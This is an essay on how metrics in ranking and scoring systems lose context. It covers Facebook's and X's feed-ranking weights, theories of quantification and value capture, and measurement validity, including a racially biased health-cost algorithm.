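# Metrics and the loss of context in systems that rank, score and classify

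## How a case becomes a score, a rank or a label

Search engines order web pages, and social-media feeds order posts. Spam filters divide messages into wanted and unwanted, league tables rank universities and hospitals, and benchmarks give AI models a percentage score on a fixed set of questions. All of them use metrics to turn a case, such as a post, a message or a hospital, into a number, a rank or a label. A metric is a rule that assigns a number to a case from things that somebody can record. Metrics are useful mainly because they let people compare more cases than anyone could examine one by one. Critics object that metrics discard a good deal of information, such as the setting that gave a remark its meaning, or the fact that two sensible people read it differently. Whether that matters depends partly on what is lost and at which step.

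### From recording to tuning

The first step is to record what can be logged. A platform can log that someone clicked, liked, replied to, shared or lingered over a post, actions usually called engagement, but it can't log that the post cheered them up. It can also log circumstances. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, for example, lists two that are used to predict whether someone will scroll past a post: the post's position in the feed and how many posts of the same type the person has seen in the past hour.

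Designers usually want to know something that nobody can observe directly, such as relevance, health need, or whether a conversation was worth having. Measurement theorists call this a construct, meaning the thing a score is meant to stand for. Designers use a proxy instead, a quantity they can record and hope rises and falls with the construct. Clicks are a proxy for relevance, and past spending on treatment can be one for health need.

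Next, people or models label the record. A contractor marks a comment as abusive or acceptable, or a model estimates how likely a viewer is to reply. The system then aggregates, or combines, several judgements or criteria into one number, label or order. If three contractors disagree about a comment, the system uses the label most of them chose. To combine likes and replies into one score, a designer decides how many likes equal one reply, and the system adds up the weighted counts.

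The system either ranks cases by their totals or labels those whose totals are above a cut-off. The choice of cut-off often has little to do with the case itself. Engineers at X, formerly Twitter, have set a spam classifier to catch as much spam as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the company's published code, X can drop a post from the feed of someone who doesn't follow the author and still show the identical post to a follower, because wrongly hiding something a person asked to see is the worse mistake.

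Finally, engineers tune the system by adjusting the model and the weights and keeping the changes that raise a chosen total. That total is the objective, the quantity they build or train the system to maximize. A metric doesn't have to be an objective. For example, a company can count comments without trying to get more of them.

### Facebook's points for meaningful interactions

In late 2017 people were liking, resharing and commenting on Facebook posts less than before, and the company chose a new metric for ranking its News Feed, "meaningful social interactions". Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (2021) reported the point values for the first half of 2018, drawing on internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen had disclosed. A like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji (angry, sad, "haha" and so on) or a reshare with no added text earned 5, and a reply to an event invitation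 earned 15. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. To be significant, it had to contain at least five different tokens (roughly, words) or, for shares and messages, a photo or video. Facebook could then multiply the total by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group or 0.3 for strangers.

Before any adjustment for closeness, three posts can each score 300 points: one with 300 likes, one with 60 angry reactions at 5 points each, and one with long comments from ten people at 30 points each. A comment needs only five different words to count as long, whether it consoles a widow or attacks a neighbour over a parking space. The closeness multiplier separates some of these cases, since ten long comments between strangers score only 90 points, but it doesn't distinguish quarrels from kindness among friends.

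At least three different things can drop out of a total like that 300.

Context here means facts about a case's setting that change what a recorded signal means. A Facebook employee wrote in December 2019 that people in Myanmar took the "haha" reaction as an insult on posts that were not jokes. At the time, Facebook still gave all reactions the same weight. It presumably had users' countries in its records, but the scale gave the emoji one value everywhere. Context can be lost when a case is recorded, or it can be recorded and then lost when signals are weighted, which is easier to fix.

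Ambiguity is harder to repair, because more facts do not always settle it. A case is ambiguous when it supports more than one reasonable reading. A teasing comment between old friends may be both affectionate and slightly cruel, and people who know them both may disagree about which it is more. A labeller who has to tick one box cannot record that disagreement.

Aggregation also removes differences between people's standards. Two people can agree about what happened under a post and still disagree about whether it was worth seeing, because one enjoys a heated argument and the other dreads it. Facebook's own polling found that many users put a low value on having their posts reshared, since they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Other users may have liked being reshared, but the scale used a single number for both groups.

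### Where the weights came from, and what staff found later

Facebook's staff put the first version together in just over a month. According to Metz, they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. The answers suggested that people cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, which helped the company adjust how it weighted relationships. Staff also analysed experiments that gave some posts a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. So the scale partly reflects how well each kind of feedback gets people to post again. Facebook has good reason to measure this, but it is different from how meaningful people find the feedback.

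Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told Metz that the research looked quite limited, because the document mentions no questions about the content of posts or their comments. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that the metric was based on a significant amount of internal and external research, and that the company ran three tests on subsets of users before launch.

By the company's own measures the change worked. It was "beneficial for most metrics" during 2018, including daily users, revenue and time in the feed, according to a research note from November 2019. But in November 2018 another staff member found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed when they looked at 13 other popular publishers and domains. An internal note from April 2019 relayed complaints from European political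 parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. This is weaker evidence than the click data, because the party was describing its own conduct and parties have other reasons to go negative.

The angry reaction has the best-documented history. One employee had asked whether making reactions worth five likes would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to Nieman Lab (2021), summarising *Washington Post* reporting. Facebook cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points and then, in autumn 2020, planned to cut it to zero. Once it had done so, company data scientists found that users got less misinformation and less graphic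 violence and were just as active. Public relations also influenced the choice of weight. Metz quotes a planning document from that July in which staff consulted the communications department on whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

Adjusting a total after it has been calculated can have too little effect. Nieman Lab describes a penalty that halved the score of posts the company's systems classified as bad. A few posts had scores as high as a billion, so they stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

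### The weighted sum in X's code

Facebook's points look like a count of what has already happened to a post. But a feed has to decide whether to show a post to somebody who has not reacted to it yet, and for that it needs predictions. X's code has the general form:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₙ × pₙ)

Here p₁ is the predicted probability that this viewer takes the first action, such as liking the post, and w₁ is the weight on that action. Actions that signal dislike have negative weights.

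The formula itself is not new. Twitter published part of its ranking code in 2023, and Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, read off a like as worth half a retweet, a reply as worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answers as worth 75. (Another listing, *Engagement Weight Calculator*, has a reply at 13.5. Twitter updated the file soon after release, which may explain the gap.) In January 2026 X released a rebuilt system that predicted 15 kinds of action, but PPC Land (2026) noted that the weights were absent. They arrived on 13 August 2026. By then the model was making about sixty predictions for each post, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. These are some of the main weights:

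| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or share by direct message | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

X's ranking code multiplies the weights for a like (0.5) and a report (−234) by probabilities, not counts, according to a comment in the code relayed in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). The average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. X added the comment the day after readers divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly announced that one report cancels 468 likes. With typical probabilities, such as a 5% chance that a viewer likes a post and a 0.005% chance that they report it, the like term adds 0.025 to the score and the report term subtracts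 about 0.012, less than half as much.

*X published the real rules of reach* (2026) notes that, according to a comment in the code, the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often people take it. Copying a link gets 20 partly because few people do it. The published weights don't separate these two factors, so they don't show that X values a copied link forty times as much as a like.

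A system like this makes predictions for each viewer separately, which preserves differences in how people behave. But it uses the same weights for everyone, so a likely reply adds the same amount for a person who enjoys replying as for one who gets drawn into arguments and regrets it afterwards.

X also adjusts scores after the sum, and some of these adjustments restore a little context. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes several. Each further post by the same author counts for less, down to a floor of 25% of its score. Posts from accounts that the viewer does not follow lose a quarter of their score. When two people follow each other, a predicted reply to an original post counts 20 instead of 5. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, explained that last change in a post quoted by Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026). He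 said that predicted replies had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, and that the company knew angry replies were part of it. Like Facebook's closeness multiplier, the change uses the relationship between two people as a hint about what a reply means, without anyone looking at the reply.

The weights change between releases. Mick, who goes through each release with an AI model's help in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, found that the "not interested" weight went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December 2026. The weight for a like also rose, to 0.708, so the penalty shrank relative to a like, from about 86 times its size to about 79. Only relative sizes affect the order of posts, so a change to one weight is easy to misread without the rest of the table. Commenters under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* also objected that nobody outside the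 company can confirm that the live site runs the published code.

### Five views of the loss

People draw different conclusions from systems like these. Some think a number has to leave out its setting to be usable by people outside that setting, so no better table of weights would have recovered what the commenters under a Facebook post knew about each other. Many measurement researchers blame the instrument, and think a score with better construct validity, one that measures more of what it is named for, would lose much less of what matters. Others hold that a crude count does little harm until a company starts to maximise it and publishers and politicians start to write for it. Some philosophers deny that a like and a comment have a correct relative weight, because consolation, argument and amusement are good in different ways and do not fit on one scale. Defenders of simple rules think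 leaving out context often improves decisions, because people who try to weigh every circumstance do so inconsistently and let their prejudices influence them.

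## The view that any usable number must leave out context

Some historians, sociologists and philosophers think that large institutions can only use a number once somebody has taken the context out of it. Facebook's staff put their point scale together in little over a month, but on this view more time would not have helped much with what it missed.

### Numbers for strangers

The argument starts with large institutions, such as ministries and universities, that have to act on reports from many places. Most of the people who read these reports have never met the people who wrote them, so the reports have to make sense to someone who doesn't know the place. The readers also want to add the reports up, which only works if everybody has reported on the same thing in the same way. So the institution drops whatever depends on local knowledge or on one reporter's sense of what mattered in a particular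 case. The information that remains has little detail, but it means roughly the same thing everywhere.

The historian Theodore Porter developed this account in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), a history of how quantified arguments such as cost-benefit analysis came to dominate politics and management. Porter treats information as a special kind of communication, between strangers with no shared experience to draw on. C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, illustrates the idea with his own marking in *The Limits of Data*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology (2024). For each student essay he writes several paragraphs of comments and gives a letter grade. In the comments he can judge one essay on its originality and another on how precisely it explains Aristotle, and he can refer to what he and the student discussed in class. A dean or an employer would struggle to follow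 these comments, and nobody could average a thousand of them. The student learns much less from the grade, but it goes straight into a grade point average that any employer can read.

In *C. Thi Nguyen on Why Measuring Everything Ruins Everything*, an interview with Mounk, Nguyen explained that a grade leaves out both the background that teacher and student share and the teacher's freedom to decide, essay by essay, what is worth judging. A grade that depended on that background would not make sense to people who don't share it, and grades could not be combined if every teacher used that freedom.

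Porter gives an older example from land measurement. In England a hide was the amount of land that would support an average family, so a hide in a fertile valley was smaller than a hide on poor soil. To count the hides in an estate, an assessor had to know the soil, the fish in the rivers, the deer in the woods and how drought affected them all. A distant official cannot know all this but can work with acres, and societies tend to move from measures like the hide to measures like the acre as their governments centralise. If a king gives each soldier ten acres, they all get the same area, but some may not get enough to feed a family.

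The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens, in *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), examined what they call commensuration, the step at which unlike things become amounts of the same thing. If one estate is good for grazing and another for fishing, recording them as 40 and 60 acres replaces a difference in kind with a difference in size. Commensuration takes work, and people could often have chosen a different measure, such as yield or rent. It also lets people compare things they previously could not, which is usually why they want it.

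Porter argues that officials use numbers they know to be poor because numbers look impartial: "Quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." An official who follows a number is harder to accuse of favouritism. Nguyen's essay connects this with what he calls mechanical objectivity, which a procedure has when anyone with the right training would get about the same result from it. The US legal limit for drivers of 0.08% blood alcohol is an example. Some people are impaired below that level and others are not impaired above it, but any officer with a breathalyser will get roughly the same reading. The loss of accuracy can be greater in other cases. Anyone can check ticket sales, for instance, but they are a poor guide to the quality of art. According to the sociologist Jennifer Lena, Congress pushed the National Endowment for the Arts towards using them as a measure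 when it worried about nepotism in federal arts funding.

### What categories forget

Counting things requires first deciding which of them to treat as the same. If everyone filling in the US census described their race in their own words, the Census Bureau could not easily total the answers, so the form offers boxes. The "Asian" box covers Korean, Chinese, Filipino and Khmer respondents. Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), describe this as deliberate institutional forgetting, in which the record keeps each person's box but loses the differences among people in the same box.

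Sometimes the limit is practical, as when early death statistics could include no more causes of death than the form had lines. Other gaps reflect whoever designed the scheme. Bowker and Star point to the International Classification of Diseases, which many countries use to record causes of death. It had separate categories for falls from playground equipment, a chair, a wheelchair, a bed and a commode. For falls outdoors, it had one category for cliffs and another for everything else, including trees, embankments and haystacks. The scheme suited people investigating accidents in cities and hospitals much better than those investigating them on farms.

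Bowker and Star accept some forgetting, since nobody can aggregate without it, but they worry about what happens when people who use the categories forget that someone chose them. Their example supports a weaker claim than Porter's. Any classification has to lump some cases together, but working at a large scale doesn't require five categories for furniture and equipment and none for trees. Adding a category for trees would be tedious, because hundreds of national offices would have to change their forms, but it would be possible.

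### Whether the decision needed what was lost

The argument shows that a portable number omits something, but whether the omission matters depends on the decision. An acre is a bad unit for rewarding soldiers but a good one for working out how much seed to buy. Nguyen accepts this. Body mass index omits the same facts about each person whether it is used for an individual or a nation. He told Mounk that it is a terrible goal for one person's health, but that if a nation's average suddenly jumped by five points, health officials would know that something had happened and could investigate.

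A critic has to show, case by case, that the missing context would have changed people's decisions. Some of Nguyen's examples in Issues in Science and Technology do this. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry found that international efforts against sex trafficking measured success with a US State Department metric that relied on convictions of traffickers. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would convict fewer people and look worse. The charity-rating site Charity Navigator relied for years on overhead, the share of money that a charity spends internally. A clean-water charity that hired an expert in waterborne bacteria was therefore at a disadvantage against one that just shipped more machines. These failures are serious, but they look like poor choices of proxy that a better-informed designer could have avoided, so they are weak evidence that *any* usable number must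 fail in this way.

One remedy is to attach text to the number, but the text can be lost as the number is passed on. The grading system at Nguyen's university gives him a small box for notes, but administrators can't aggregate the notes, and little sign of them remains by the time senior staff see their benchmarks. The film site Rotten Tomatoes converts each review, however mixed, into a verdict of good or bad. Text can also come to serve as a score without anyone planning it. Mounk notes that American academics end recommendation letters with a coded phrase, such as "I strongly recommend" or "I enthusiastically recommend", and that readers may learn more from the adverb than from the page of description above it.

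But in his reply to Mounk, Nguyen says that when he handles admissions, he and his colleagues use the coded phrases for a rough first pass, then ignore them and read the letters to make their decisions. Text seems to stay in use when there is little enough of it for someone to read. This limits the pessimistic view, but nobody closely reads the letters of applicants rejected in the first pass.

Local measures can also survive if the people who use them share enough background. Nguyen accepts that data made by and for specialists in forensic medicine can depend on their training to be understood, and that a number must leave out more context as its audience widens. The loss is therefore a matter of degree. Computers weaken the limit further, because no administrator has to understand the separate predictions that X's feed makes for each viewer.

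Computers don't solve the problem of choosing a target. Nguyen once asked a researcher who was building an AI system to make "good art" how the team had defined it. The researcher said they used Netflix data on hours of engagement. When Nguyen objected, the team offered to use any large dataset with a better definition. He thinks no such dataset is ever likely to exist, because institutions collect at scale what they can record mechanically. Developers of models that predict "student success" can likewise train them on graduation rates but not on whether students became more thoughtful. This is the most persuasive version of the argument as applied to AI systems, but it depends on how people now collect data. In the paper discussed next, Nguyen calls the loss inevitable "for beings like us, using the methodologies we are presently using". A fast way to read a million comments could change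 how much context institutions have to give up to collect data at scale.

### Value capture

So far the cost falls on the decisions that institutions make. Nguyen's other claim concerns what metrics do to the people who live with them. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, says that value capture happens when three conditions hold:

1. A person or group has values that are rich or subtle, or is still working out what they value.
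2. Their surroundings, often an institution, present them with an explicit version of some value, typically a simplified or quantified one.
3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant part of life.

His opening example is a couple on a long European holiday with friends. They skipped the opera because it would not add to their Fitbit step counts, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily totals. He suspects that they never decided steps mattered more than friendship, which, unlike steps, had no number.

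Value capture differs from gaming a measure. A dean who adjusts admissions to protect a school's ranking may still want what the dean wanted before, and is responding to a bad incentive. A captured dean has come to think that being a better school means having a higher rank. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it, does not cover this change in what a person values. Value capture can also happen without a reward, as when governments became absorbed in their place on the United Nations' Human Development Index.

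Using a simple target does not always count as capture either. Someone who wants to feel less stiff and clumsy after too much time at a laptop may aim for a number of steps, because the original goal is hard to act on day by day. After a few months they keep, change or drop the target depending on whether they feel any better. Nguyen regards this as controlled use of a proxy, because they still judge the target by the richer aim. Likewise, an applicant who wants to work on immigration reform can consult law school rankings because a well-known school brings influence, but still choose a lower-ranked one that teaches activism better.

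In theory, people who use a metric as a convenient check differ from people captured by it in whether they would ever overrule the number. In practice the difference is hard to see, because both may look the same from outside. Nguyen describes academics who would still say they care about truth and understanding but who judge a paper's success by its citations. He calls this application capture. He also reports hearing from many people who started wearing a Fitbit for their health and realised years later that they had forgotten about health.

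Nguyen argues that adopting an institution's metrics unaltered is bad, even when people choose to do it, because nobody has fitted those values to them. Drawing on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, he says that people find out which goals suit them by living with them for a while and noticing whether they feel absorbed or bored. Nguyen was miserable when he tried to move up the difficulty scale in rock climbing, and happy once he looked for elegant climbs instead. An institution has no access to that kind of feedback, and it chooses its metrics so that it can count and compare. Taking part in the choice helps only somewhat. When humanities staff at his university agreed on shared goals, they settled on 5% more faculty posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen had also wanted creative work and diverse intellectual interests, but no one could see how a changing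 set of representatives would track those over the years.

In *The Value of Value Capture*, the philosopher Michael Ridge (2021) argues that a badly fitted value is sometimes the better one to have. He was replying to an earlier version of the argument, in Nguyen's 2020 book on games. Ridge says values can be wrong in two senses, by being false or by making a person's life go worse, and these usually but not always go together. One example is a person at high risk of alcoholism who would ideally drink now and then. Each drink seems worth having because it brings real pleasure at a tiny risk, but if that risk were one in a thousand, a thousand drinks would carry a 63% chance of disaster. This person is better off believing that they must never drink, even if that is false, and an app that counts their sober time to the minute may help them believe it.

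Nguyen can accept much of this, since in his 2024 paper he denies that capture is always wrong and treats it as a trade-off between efficiency and fit. He could add that someone who adopts a strict rule for good reasons is using a proxy under control. But Ridge's case is still a problem for the account of control, which requires people to ask now and then whether the rule serves them. For the drinker, asking that question is itself the danger. Ridge's exception covers choices in which small risks accumulate, and he limits his defence to schemes that people take up freely outside work, so it does not extend to law school applicants.

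### The US law school rankings

Nguyen's main evidence is *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. They conducted more than 200 interviews with law students, deans and other administrators, and studied online discussions among applicants. As Nguyen recounts their findings, law schools were not ranked until the magazine *US News & World Report* began ranking them. Before then, applicants read about schools, visited them and talked to people. They had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be, because some schools specialised in research, others in corporate law and others in serving poor local communities. After the ranking appeared, most applicants organised their choice around it. Most seemed to care about rank directly, and not only because employers did.

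The schools also changed. The ranking depended mostly on the grades and admission-test scores of incoming students and the employment rate of graduates. A school that focused on something else, such as its local community, fell in the ranking and quickly lost donations and applicants. Espeland and Sauder report that most schools gave up their distinctive missions and worked on improving the factors that the ranking counted.

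The evidence about schools' incentives is strong, since deans could see their schools losing money, but the evidence about students is weaker. People who discuss rankings online are probably more preoccupied with them than the average applicant, and "I want the best school I can get into" may be shorthand for wanting a job. The study makes a good case that applicants came to reason in terms of rank, but it is harder to tell how many valued rank itself and how many used it as a proxy for something else.

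In November 2022 Yale Law School, long ranked first, announced that it would stop supplying data to *US News*. Its dean, Heather Gerken, argued that the formula discouraged schools from supporting public-interest careers and giving need-based aid. Harvard withdrew the same day, and dozens of other schools followed. *US News* continued to rank them all using public data. In 2023 it revised the formula to give more weight to jobs and bar-exam results, less to test scores and reputation, and full credit for graduates in fellowships funded by their own schools.

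As Nguyen's picture suggests, the schools could stop cooperating but could not stop the magazine from ranking them. His view that users cannot adjust the formula fits this case less well, because some schools did get it changed, though it took a revolt by the most prestigious ones in the country. An applicant or a small regional school has no such leverage. The new formula still puts every school in a single ranking, so a school that serves its neighbourhood gains only if that work leads to jobs and exam passes.

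### *The Score* and its critics

Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) groups the features of bureaucratic scoring under four headings: Rules, Scale, Parts and Control. It starts by asking why points and rankings make games absorbing but make so much of working life dreary. A board game spells out what counts as explicitly as any bureaucracy does, and this lets players throw themselves into a goal such as collecting imaginary sheep. Nguyen told Mounk that it took him about a year to see that games therefore refute his long-held view that institutional scores are bad because they are explicit and leave no room for discretion.

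Nguyen's new answer is that people can change games. They can invent house rules, play something else or go home, and nobody needs to compare one player's score in *Mario* with another's. A metric has to stay fixed because its only use is comparison. Games also keep a player's goal separate from their purpose. The goal of a card night is to win and the purpose is to have fun, so someone who loses but enjoys it hasn't wasted the evening. The climbing grades served Nguyen well for about five years and taught him to notice how he moved, before they made him miserable. On this view, which is more generous to scores than the 2024 paper, a crude score is a good way to get into an activity but a bad thing to be stuck with.

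Mounk raised prices as a counterexample. A price is as portable as any number, yet a bakery can sell cheap croissants to people who want breakfast and expensive ones to people who care about pastry, and both can stay in business. The same metric can accommodate different values because no one has to agree on what a croissant is for. Nguyen conceded that prices are more open in this way, but thought that they miss whatever only a few people can appreciate. His wife's grandparents had a house with hidden staircases and an intricate food garden. The developers who bought it tore out the staircases and laid concrete and grass, because most buyers would not pay for the oddities. The loss therefore seems to depend on how many people have to agree on a number before it takes effect, and not simply on its being a number.

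Other readers doubt that games are as separate from life as the book needs them to be. Henderson, in *Value capture is monocropping for the soul*, recalls joking during a game about somebody's mother, who had recently died. The joke hurt enough to end the game, and Henderson asks for a fuller account of where games stop. Mounk brings up people who turn a hobby into a living, such as video game streamers, and find after some years that the joy has gone. The rules are the same, but losing now threatens their income.

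David Runciman, an honorary professor of politics at Cambridge, argued in the London Review of Books in June 2026 that the split between liberating games and oppressive metrics is too sharp, because arbitrary rules produce both effects. In his view, societies need scoring systems to curb arbitrary power, but these systems also encourage it, and people often have no alternative to them. Boing Boing's *Games matter because games don't matter, says a philosopher* quotes more of the review. Runciman writes that university rankings "are corrupting because they are useful", and that scores often broke the private codes of the "self-serving professors, bishops and dukes" who used to make the decisions.

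The point about arbitrary rules doesn't quite address Nguyen's answer, which depends on whether people can leave or change the rules. The point about usefulness is harder to answer, and Nguyen half agrees with it. He told Mounk that when a deeply sexist institution won't admit its sexism, a blunt figure may be the only thing that gets through to it, such as a staff that is 5% women when women do just as well on standard measures. He added that outsiders find it very hard to tell bias from subtle expertise, and that he once thought admirers of John Coltrane were poseurs. If he is right, the context that a metric leaves out will sometimes be an excuse insiders used for their bias. Martin (2026), in *Book Review*, notes that near the end of the book Nguyen considers whether people who have no other game to play can stop, and admits that he doesn't have a great answer.

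## The view that the fault lies in poor measurement

In Nguyen's examples of anti-trafficking policy and charity rating, officials and raters used convictions or overhead as proxies for something else without checking how good those proxies were. Measurement researchers think this explains most of what people blame on numbers. They think the damage happens when designers substitute a proxy for the construct, often without noticing. Other people can examine that step and often repair it without giving up the number.

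*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) brought this argument to computer science from psychology, education and political science, where researchers have long had to measure constructs such as intelligence and ideology. Operationalising a construct means choosing a rule for inferring it from recordable quantities, along with all the assumptions the rule needs. Someone who uses income to measure socioeconomic status, for example, assumes that an artist with a large fortune and a small income has low status. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms researchers attribute to unfair algorithms come from assumptions like this. Computer scientists tend to miss these assumptions because they treat the construct and its measure as the same thing.

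The mismatch can be simple. Britain's Universal Credit system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages they received in one month. Human Rights Watch found that if someone's £1,000 salary arrived on 30 March and again on 29 April, the system could count £2,000 as their monthly wage and cut their benefit. The system already held the payment dates, which would have supplied the missing context. Its developers could have found the fault by checking whether the result changed when the month started on a different day.

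### Reliability and the kinds of validity

That check tests reliability, which is whether a measure gives the same result when the thing it measures has not changed. Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test results. His teaching can hardly have changed that much, so the scores probably reflected something else. Jacobs and Wallach leave out agreement between raters, which matters more when people do the labelling.

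A reliable measure can still be wrong. If someone measures a person's height several times, each reading is the true height plus an error:

readingₙ = h + εₙ

The average of many readings approaches the true value if the errors are as likely to be too high as too low, but not if they are mostly in one direction. Men on dating sites overstate their height more often than women do, and by more, so averaging a million profiles would give a very precise but exaggerated figure for the average height difference between the sexes.

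Validity concerns this second kind of problem. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven kinds, each with its own test:

| Kind of validity | Test |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else, and combine the parts sensibly? |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with trusted measures of the same construct? |
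| Discriminant | Do the scores differ from measures of other constructs, except where the constructs really are related? |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict related things that did not go into them? |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores support what researchers already expect of the construct? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the scores, and is it acceptable? |

A measure can pass some of these tests and fail others. Facebook's points for meaningful interactions look plausible but fail a discriminant test, because a long quarrel earned as many points as a long message of sympathy. Agreement between measures can also mislead. Risk scores that count arrests as crimes tend to agree with one another, and all of them miss crimes that never led to an arrest. Jacobs and Wallach therefore treat validity as a matter of degree and say that people have to argue for it with several kinds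 of evidence.

### Messick on consequences

The last row of the table comes from Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, describes two basic faults in a score. It can leave out part of what it is meant to measure, or it can vary with something irrelevant. A history test written in difficult English has the second fault, because pupils who know the history but read poorly lose marks.

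Messick applies the same standards to portfolios, clinical appraisals and other judgements in words. A teacher who replaces grades with comments still has to show that the comments reflect the pupil's work. He also warns that realistic, detailed tasks contain clues that can help or hinder people for reasons unrelated to the skill being assessed, so keeping more context can make an assessment worse. The way scores are combined also needs checking. If an algebra test is used to place students in remedial algebra or calculus, a total score lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another that calculus may require. Setting a minimum for each skill might place students better.

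Messick starts from the idea that a score's meaning includes what people should do because of it. Names such as "competence" and "intelligence" already imply that more is better. He concludes that "validity judgments are value judgments" and that the effects of acting on a score are part of the evidence about whether people have interpreted it correctly.

Messick's rule is narrower than it may seem. Suppose a college admits few applicants from poor schools because its mathematics test correctly shows that they have learned less mathematics. In Messick's view, this may be a serious social policy problem, but it doesn't make the test invalid. The result would count against the test if the applicants failed because the questions assumed they knew about sailing. Jacobs and Wallach go further and say that people should not use a measurement where the consequences would compromise values they want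 to uphold. A specialist applying Messick's rule can often decide whether a harm counts against the score by tracing its cause, but applying theirs also requires someone to say which values to uphold.

### Health cost and health need

Jacobs and Wallach return several times to a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Outside researchers rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but Obermeyer's team had its inputs, the quantity it predicted and the patients'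 medical records.

The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, excluding race, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the following year. The health system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

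The gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. A low bill can mean that someone is well or that they did not get care, and the algorithm treated both the same way.

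The study gives two estimates of what a remedy would do. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The paper's abstract features these figures, but the simulation relied on patients' actual health, which an algorithm has to predict. The researchers also trained three new models on the same kind of data to predict different quantities, which is closer to what a developer could do. These are the results for patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores:

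| Quantity predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the group, though the model then found fewer of the most expensive patients.

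The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among white patients with the same scores. The maker and the researchers then kept the model's inputs and training method but had it predict an index that combined health with cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

This is strong evidence for the measurement view. Most of the measured bias disappeared, even though the new number was just as portable as the old one and nobody had to read more about any patient. Doctors' judgement had reduced the bias much less. They saw contextual information from patients' records before deciding, but the patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illness at each score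 level would have given 26.9%. The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, since enrolment also depended on administrative rules and on which practice a patient attended.

The repaired measure is also flawed because it counts only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed, and people who struggle to get care presumably have more undiagnosed conditions.

### How easy the fault is to find

Jacobs and Wallach present the low share of Black patients among those selected, 18%, as a warning sign, but it was a weak one because Black patients made up only about 12% of the sample. The fault became clear when researchers compared scores with illness, which required medical records. Such checks may not need much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a tool called AEquity, which its developers tested on 1,024 patients, about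 3% of the available data. They report that it could identify which of the three quantities in the table above produced the least bias, though somebody still had to record that quantity beforehand.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that giving a model more information can make its predictions worse when nobody has recorded the outcome it is meant to predict. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If location has little effect on whether people commit crimes, that person has probably committed fewer, because heavy policing turns more offences into arrests. A model given the neighbourhood will correctly predict more future arrests for that person. If a court reads the prediction as a risk of crime, the extra information will have raised the estimate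 when it should have lowered it.

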